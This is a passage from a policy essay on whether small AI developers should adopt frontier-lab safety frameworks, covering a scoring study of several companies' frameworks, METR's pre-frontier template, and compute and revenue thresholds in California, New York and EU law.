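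Cohere's rule for release is also too weak. The company considers a model safe to launch if tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. Suppose an old model and a new one both agree to 2% of requests for malware, but only the new model writes code that runs. The refusal test would show no regression, even though the new model is more dangerous. Comparing versions also doesn't show whether the first version was good enough.

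### What Cohere's 8% means

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the results for consistency.

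| Score | Anthropic | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere | Median of all 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 34% | 24% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 17% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 18% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 24% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 38% | 10% | 18% | 7% | 20% |

Anthropic came first and Cohere last. The scores apply to Anthropic's framework of May 2025 and the first version of Naver's. They measure what a company promises in its framework, which may differ from what it does. G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind (20%), but that doesn't mean its models are safer. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, as they disclose. Even if they scored it fairly, it may have done well because it reflects their own idea of a good framework.

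Cohere's score could mean that its document lacks substance, or that the scoring criteria measure something Cohere never set out to do. The criteria do emphasize catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. Cohere got 10% for covering these risks and zero for assurance processes, which are meant to show that a model won't cause harm without being directed to.

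The weights also lower Cohere's score. Cohere earned 75% for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, the highest mark of any company on that criterion, but this added less than half a point to its total because the criterion counts for only 0.6%. It makes up 15% of a part worth 40% of risk modelling, which is worth 40% of a heading that counts for a quarter of the total (0.15 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25). By comparison, the criteria on assurance processes add up to about 5.2%.

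If Cohere had received the best mark that any company achieved for assurance processes and for coverage of catastrophic risks, its total would have risen from 8% to about 13%, still well below the median. This is only a rough correction, because other criteria also depend on a company having capability thresholds. Cohere describes its security controls in some detail but got 19% for them, probably in part because the criterion requires measures tied to thresholds that Cohere doesn't have.

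Cohere's governance scores support the less flattering explanation. A company can say who handles incidents, how staff can report problems and what the board sees, whether it is worried about pandemics or biased hiring. Cohere scored 0% on all of these and had the lowest governance score of the 12 companies. It got 10% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model, while ten other companies got at least 50%. A bank would reasonably expect a supplier to provide this information.

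A company can set a risk tolerance, the most harm it is willing to accept, for harms that aren't catastrophic. Cohere could have required, for instance, that its model's rate of omitting relevant experience be no more than one percentage point higher for women's CVs than for men's. It set no such limit for any of the four harms it listed. Cohere's list of risks is more suitable than the yardstick's, but the company promised too little about those risks.

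On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading the field. Naver tied with OpenAI for the best mark on board oversight, and G42 had the best mark for outside audits. Frontier labs could learn from these companies' safety frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues point out that a company under less scrutiny may find it easier to publish promises it doesn't keep.

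### Signatories without a framework

METR lists six companies that signed the Seoul pledge but hadn't published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two other signatories published something different. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral still had no safety framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score in its 2026 index, and urged it to publish one. The institute's reviewers say that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, hadn't published a framework either, but it got a D-minus, largely because of the Chinese rules it works under. The best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The index doesn't cover Magic,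 Naver, G42 or Cohere. It sorts frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues do, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

Mistral may have rejected the idea of a safety framework, or decided that writing one wasn't worth the trouble. Its leaders' public remarks suggest that it rejected the idea, but nobody has written the argument down for customers to examine. Cohere's document is thin, but it is more useful because it gives them something to examine.

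### When the labs loosen their promises

A company that copies a frontier lab's safety promises also has to decide which version to copy, because these have changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold.

Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft framework from February 2025 with the final version from August and found that "would" had become "may". xAI had also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

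The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework made one threshold vaguer by referring to "historical rates" instead of giving a twofold acceleration of AI research as an example. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an appropriate governance function. But the update added new topics, including manipulation and misalignment, so it wasn't simply a retreat. Anthropic relaxed one of its security requirements a week before releasing a model that the requirement covered. By contrast, the company published a long explanation when it gave up its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

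Loosening a promise can improve it if the original was unrealistic. But unless the developer lists its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether it was fixing a mistake or backing out of a commitment, and a startup that downloads the current text may never know that a stricter version existed.

Clauses about competitors could do the most damage when smaller companies copy them. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar provisions, so if one lab lowers its standards, the others may follow. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one.

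Some larger company nearly always offers a more capable model than a small developer does, so a copied clause might excuse the small developer from the day it publishes its framework. Often this would be fair, because a modest general chatbot adds little to what people can already get. It would be wrong for a startup whose model designs proteins better than any lab's general assistant. It could also be wrong for a developer that releases its model's weights and compares them with a lab's hosted model, because the hosted model has filters and account checks around it.

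There is no sign yet that Magic, Naver, G42 or Cohere has adopted any of these weaker clauses. All four had published a framework by February 2025, before most of the changes.

### Where a framework fits

The frontier labs wrote their frameworks for harms that could be very large, hard to reverse and newly possible with a new model. Magic could plausibly contribute to some of these harms if its models became good enough at hacking or AI research. G42 has reason to worry about biological harms because of its interest in biological design tools. Such harms are unlikely to come from Naver's shopping and search services or from a Cohere model that summarises contracts, but the risk is higher for any powerful model whose weights either company releases.

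Magic can run benchmarks and hire a few experts, but would struggle to repeat a frontier lab's long trials with novices. Naver and G42 have the staff for committees and audits. Cohere can test its models before delivery and monitor the services it hosts, but has to leave the rest to its customers. The companies' limited resources matter less here than they did for red-teaming, because a developer whose models are far below a threshold needs only a cheap test to show that they still are.

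The frameworks mostly leave out everyday failures. Insecure code is an obvious risk for Magic, which sells a coding model, but it isn't among the four threats in Magic's policy. Cohere's table does include it. Magic may well deal with insecure code elsewhere, since its policy is about catastrophes, but a customer who reads only the policy wouldn't know.

A startup with no prospect of training a frontier model can still borrow the framework's basic rule: decide in advance which new abilities will require which new protections. The makers of the email assistant might write that it can't issue refunds by itself until it has passed the test with planted emails and the software caps the amount. They could also name the person who can refuse to approve the change.

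## Lighter rules for developers behind the frontier

The email startup's rule about refunds ties a precaution to something its product might soon be able to do. A company that trains its own models can do the same with them, running cheap tests first and paying for expensive ones only if the results justify them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy along these lines for developers whose models are well behind the best. Lawmakers have also tried to spare small companies the heaviest duties, mostly by basing those duties on computing power and money.

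### Cheap tests first

Under METR's template, a developer checks three things before it releases a model:

1. The model scores below a chosen line on every one of several general benchmarks, such as exam questions, mathematics and programming.
2. It also scores below a line on every one of several inexpensive tests of dangerous skills. These cover laboratory procedures, finding security holes in software, and the kind of programming that AI research needs.
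3. The developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If all three hold, the developer treats the risk of catastrophe as low enough to go ahead. It publishes the scores with the release and estimates how much more computing power it could use before a model crossed a threshold. If any of the three fails, the full measures apply immediately.

The general benchmarks are a rough first check, since a model that fails ordinary exam questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult experiment. The second check is for a model that is mediocre overall but good at one dangerous thing. A model that designs proteins may not answer questions in English at all, so it could pass both checks easily, and only the question about its training data would flag it. METR adds that such tools may need tests the template doesn't include.

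The full measures resemble a frontier lab's framework. The developer might give untrained people harmless tasks similar to weapons work, and compare how they do with and without the model. Before it trains a bigger model, it writes a safety case, a documented argument that the model won't cross a dangerous threshold without the right protections. An outside organisation has to approve the safety case. The developer also protects its weights against theft, pays for a yearly audit, and halts development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough. Most startups couldn't keep these promises, so it matters a lot when the full measures start to apply.

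### A small model against the scores of 2024

METR leaves the score thresholds blank. It suggests setting them safely below the scores of the best models of early 2024 and gives some scores for reference, the newest from OpenAI's o1.

Suppose a seven-person startup downloads a small open-weight model in 2026 and fine-tunes it to help laboratory technicians write up experiments. The startup sets each line ten points below GPT-4o's score. The table uses METR's reference scores for GPT-4o and invented scores for the startup's model.

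| Test | GPT-4o | Startup's line | Startup's model (invented) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.7% | 75.7% | 82% | Over |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 39.0% | 29.0% | 8% | Under |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.6% | 66.6% | 84% | Over |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.0% | 81.0% | 79% | Under |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 57.4% | 47.4% | 44% | Under |

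Real models can be this uneven. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 7.6% on SimpleQA, compared with 42.6% for the full o1.

ProtocolQA is the only test in the table that measures a dangerous skill, and the startup's model scores below the threshold, 35 points short of the 79% that human experts score. But its results on MMLU and MATH still trigger the full measures. Some of these would be pointless, because the startup can't protect weights that anyone can download. The startup borrowed its policy from a template that METR wrote for a different kind of company, one that trains foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on).

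One helpful provision sometimes lets a developer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing it with another model that someone has already tested. If the original developer published such tests, the startup could start from those results and check only what its fine-tuning changed.

A startup that downloads one of the best open-weight models will be over the general lines from the first day. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports an estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. By that estimate, the best model available for download in July 2026 was about as good on those benchmarks as the frontier in July 2025 or later. The GPT-4o version in METR's table dates from May 2024, more than a year earlier.

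When nearly every model is above a threshold, the threshold no longer helps a startup distinguish between models. The startup then has to promise measures it can't carry out, ignore its own policy, or raise the threshold. The template allows it to raise the threshold if a committee approves and the change is publicly recorded. But a company that raises its thresholds whenever the frontier moves can call itself "pre-frontier" forever, even after its models have become dangerous.

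The lines for dangerous skills should stay useful longer, because METR gives human experts' scores as well as models', and an expert's score doesn't rise when a new model comes out. A startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model can also measure how much dangerous skill it added. Suppose the laboratory test has 100 questions and the downloaded model answers 44 correctly. If the fine-tuned version answers 49, the rise could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference (the typical size of random variation) is about seven points. A rise to 65 would be about three standard errors, and the startup should then stop and consult a biologist.

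A startup also has to run the test the same way each time. GPT-4o's 57.4% comes from taking the most common of 32 answers to each question, so a startup that takes only one answer may make its own model look weaker by comparison.

### A ready-made framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is much longer and has more of the answers filled in. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary frontier developer and based it mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is in the public domain, so anyone can copy its text into their own policy.

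Developers can use ready-made thresholds. For hacking, a developer has to act when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. For biological and chemical weapons, it has to verify before release that "thousands of hours" of red-teaming can't find one method that defeats all its safeguards. Even 3,000 hours would take one full-time employee about a year and a half. Readers could reasonably guess that an eight-person startup publishing this commitment hadn't thought about it.

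Other parts adapt better to a small company. The strongest security for weights applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model already available. This is sensible because a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one they can download for free.

METR revised the example in November 2025 to cover California's new law, and added a key showing which passages come from the European code, the California law or neither. It also warned that it didn't consider the example state of the art or enough to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and that it wasn't recommending it to companies that aren't legally required to have such a document. METR's *Published company policies* repeats that both drafts are only illustrations.

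Developers can copy a finished threshold into a policy without reading it. A blank prompts them to choose a number, but they may not fill it in. On Hugging Face, most developers with a risk section left the template's prompt unanswered. A finished threshold at least gives developers something definite to disagree with, and METR's key makes it easier for them to see what they could delete.

Nobody seems to have measured how developers use either document. The short template is probably better for a small company, because its first question is whether the expensive part applies.

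### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws).

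Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A smaller company above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including information such as the model's intended uses and how to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A well-funded startup such as Magic could be in this group, since size is judged by revenue, which doesn't include investors' money. Developers below the computing threshold have none of these duties.

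The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same two thresholds. It exempts academic research at the state's universities, and its penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large developers. An earlier version defined large developers by computing power and had penalties ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

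Illinois has since passed its own law (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Unlike the other two, it requires outside evaluation (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

The European rules cover more developers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. CSIS notes that regulators can also designate smaller models, and that the EU counts harms such as rights violations and large-scale manipulation among the risks.

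| | California and New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 for presumed systemic risk, and regulators can designate smaller models |
| Revenue | More than $500 million for the heaviest duties | No minimum |
| Fine-tuner using someone else's model | Probably outside unless its own training is enormous | Takes on a developer's duties if the modification is large |
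| Relief | Lighter duties below $500 million, none below the computing line | Less paperwork for open-source models without systemic risk |

These laws partly copied what the labs were already doing. California's legislators called published frameworks an industry best practice, and CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing company practice. METR proposed such frameworks, the labs wrote them, California made them compulsory, and METR then wrote an example framework based partly on California's law. Because these sources drew on one another, a startup that finds the same list of threats in all of them has not found four independent opinions.

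### Where fine-tuners stand

The American threshold counts the computing power used for the original training plus any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. This stops a lab from avoiding the law by splitting its training into stages. An ordinary developer who fine-tunes a very large model is probably not covered, because California and New York both define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The wording leaves some room to argue that such a developer is covered.

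The amounts involved are tiny in comparison. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new data, this gives:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18

That is about a twenty-millionth of the American threshold.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes responsible for a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the fine-tuner would need more than 10^24, about 200,000 times what this example used. The guidelines treat later work by the original developer, or by someone else on its behalf, as part of the same model. If a contractor fine-tuned a model for the lab that developed it, the lab would therefore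 remain responsible.

Computing power is a reasonable measure of a company's spending but a poor measure of the danger a fine-tuner adds. Undoing a model's unlearning takes very little training, and training on a small set of specialist biology data could matter more than training on a huge set of customer emails. Both would use far less than a third of the original training compute. METR's third check would catch the biology data, which suggests it is worth adding a question about the data's contents to any rule based on computing power.

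### Why exempt developers may adopt the forms anyway

A startup below every threshold may still adopt a frontier safety framework because a customer wants one. A bank's lawyers might put California's requirements on a checklist and send it to all the bank's AI suppliers, including one that summarises meeting notes. It's unclear how often this happens, but government buyers already send small vendors a form designed for companies that built the whole system.

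A startup's ownership can also affect which rules apply to it, because both American laws combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. A 20-person company that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer if a technology giant controlled it.

Other startups may expect the law to reach them later. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. A state department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. Congress could instead override state AI laws, as a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have done for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year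 preemption of state laws* (2026)).

Law may influence startups beyond what it requires. The survey by Bessen and colleagues suggested this when it found a link between European privacy law and AI principles. Both American laws also let developers publish the required information in a system card or model card, which gives a startup that expects to be covered one day a practical reason to use the same format from the start.

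The copied document may be less binding on the startup, though. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. An exempt startup can publish the same framework and break it without facing that penalty. Laws against deceiving customers may still apply, but a buyer who wants an enforceable promise should put it in the contract.

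### How soon small developers could handle dangerous models

The best argument that frontier practices fit small developers is that frontier capabilities are soon within their reach. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, put open-weight models less than a year behind the frontier in November 2025 and noted that the lag had shrunk. The more recent Singapore estimate is 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

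A steady lag behind the frontier doesn't keep people safe. If frontier models become dangerous one year and open-weight models catch up to that level the next, a startup can then download an equally dangerous model while still being behind the frontier.

This may already be happening with biology. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added protections to a model because they couldn't rule out that it would give serious help with biological weapons. Even if open-weight models lag by 12 months, they would reach a similar general level by August 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards.

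Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. If the general lag also held for hacking, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. A small developer who built a coding assistant on that equivalent would face the same kind of misuse risk as a frontier lab, without the lab's account checks or security staff.

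There are good reasons to doubt parts of this. The three labs acted as a precaution, so their decisions don't show that the models could help someone make a weapon. The estimate relies on common benchmarks, and models that imitate stronger ones can look closer to them in ability than they are, as the early imitations of ChatGPT did. Small developers also often choose small models because they are cheap to run, and those lag further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models do.

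Still, the argument is strong enough to reject a company's size, or its distance from the leaders, as proof that its models are harmless. It is a much weaker reason for a small developer to copy a frontier framework in full. A startup that knows its model might be dangerous in biology needs a biology test, but it can skip the committee and the six-monthly report.

### Who should answer for a modified model

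Even if small developers do handle dangerous models, most of the responsibility may belong to the company that trained the original. That company chose the training data and decided to release the weights, which it can't take back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Fine-tuners can't do this filtering because they start with a model that has already been trained.

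Testing a model once at the source is also much more efficient. Han and Takahashi found 2,688 models that people had derived from four small originals. If a thorough test of dangerous skills took a week, testing the originals would take four weeks and testing every derivative would take more than fifty years. Before release, the original developer can also have testers try to retrain the model to cause harm. Every later fine-tuner could then learn something from the results about how easily the safeguards can be removed.

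But the original developer can't foresee that someone will add data on pathogens or remove the model's refusals. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, in some cases including modified copies. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS finds that none of the newer state bills revived the requirement. Developers who release open weights could hardly have met it.

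Some original developers also do too little, and others are out of a regulator's reach. If the company that trained a model never tested it, a startup can't honestly say that someone else has dealt with the problem. The startup could choose another model, run a cheap test itself or avoid uses where the gap matters. New York's law lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so the original developer may blame the startup that relied on it.

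The fairest way to divide safety duties is by what each developer controls. The developer that trains the original model should filter the data, test for the most serious dangers and publish the results. A developer that fine-tunes the model should be responsible for what it changed, including refusals it removed by accident. A company that hosts the model should watch for abuse. A startup that does all three has all of these duties, however small it is.

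### What to ask of a small developer

The labs' frameworks and the laws based on them are meant to prevent disasters. California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A small developer's model could contribute to such a disaster if it has specialist knowledge of biology or unusual skill at hacking, and the chance grows as the best open-weight models improve. The chance remains remote for a fine-tuned model that sorts invoices and can do nothing the original model couldn't.

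Most small developers can carry out METR's first stage, because the benchmarks are inexpensive and one engineer can run them, but they lack the resources for the second, which includes trials on human volunteers and yearly audits. A shared testing service, run by a public institute or the original developers, could cover part of the second stage. Until one exists, a startup whose model fails a hazard test may have to withhold it or use a weaker one.

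The thresholds exclude almost all other harms. One teenager's death is far below the threshold of 50 deaths, and a wrong dose or a leaked contract wouldn't count at all. Laws about particular products, such as California's companion-chatbot rules and the EU's ban on nudification apps, handle these harms better because they apply regardless of how much computing power a developer used.

The startup with the laboratory assistant could fit the useful part of all this on one page. It could name the original model and link to its developer's safety tests, list the new training data, and give the laboratory-procedure scores before and after fine-tuning. It could also state the score at which it would stop and ask a biologist. It should also report how often the assistant copies a measurement wrongly, the mistake its customers are most likely to encounter.
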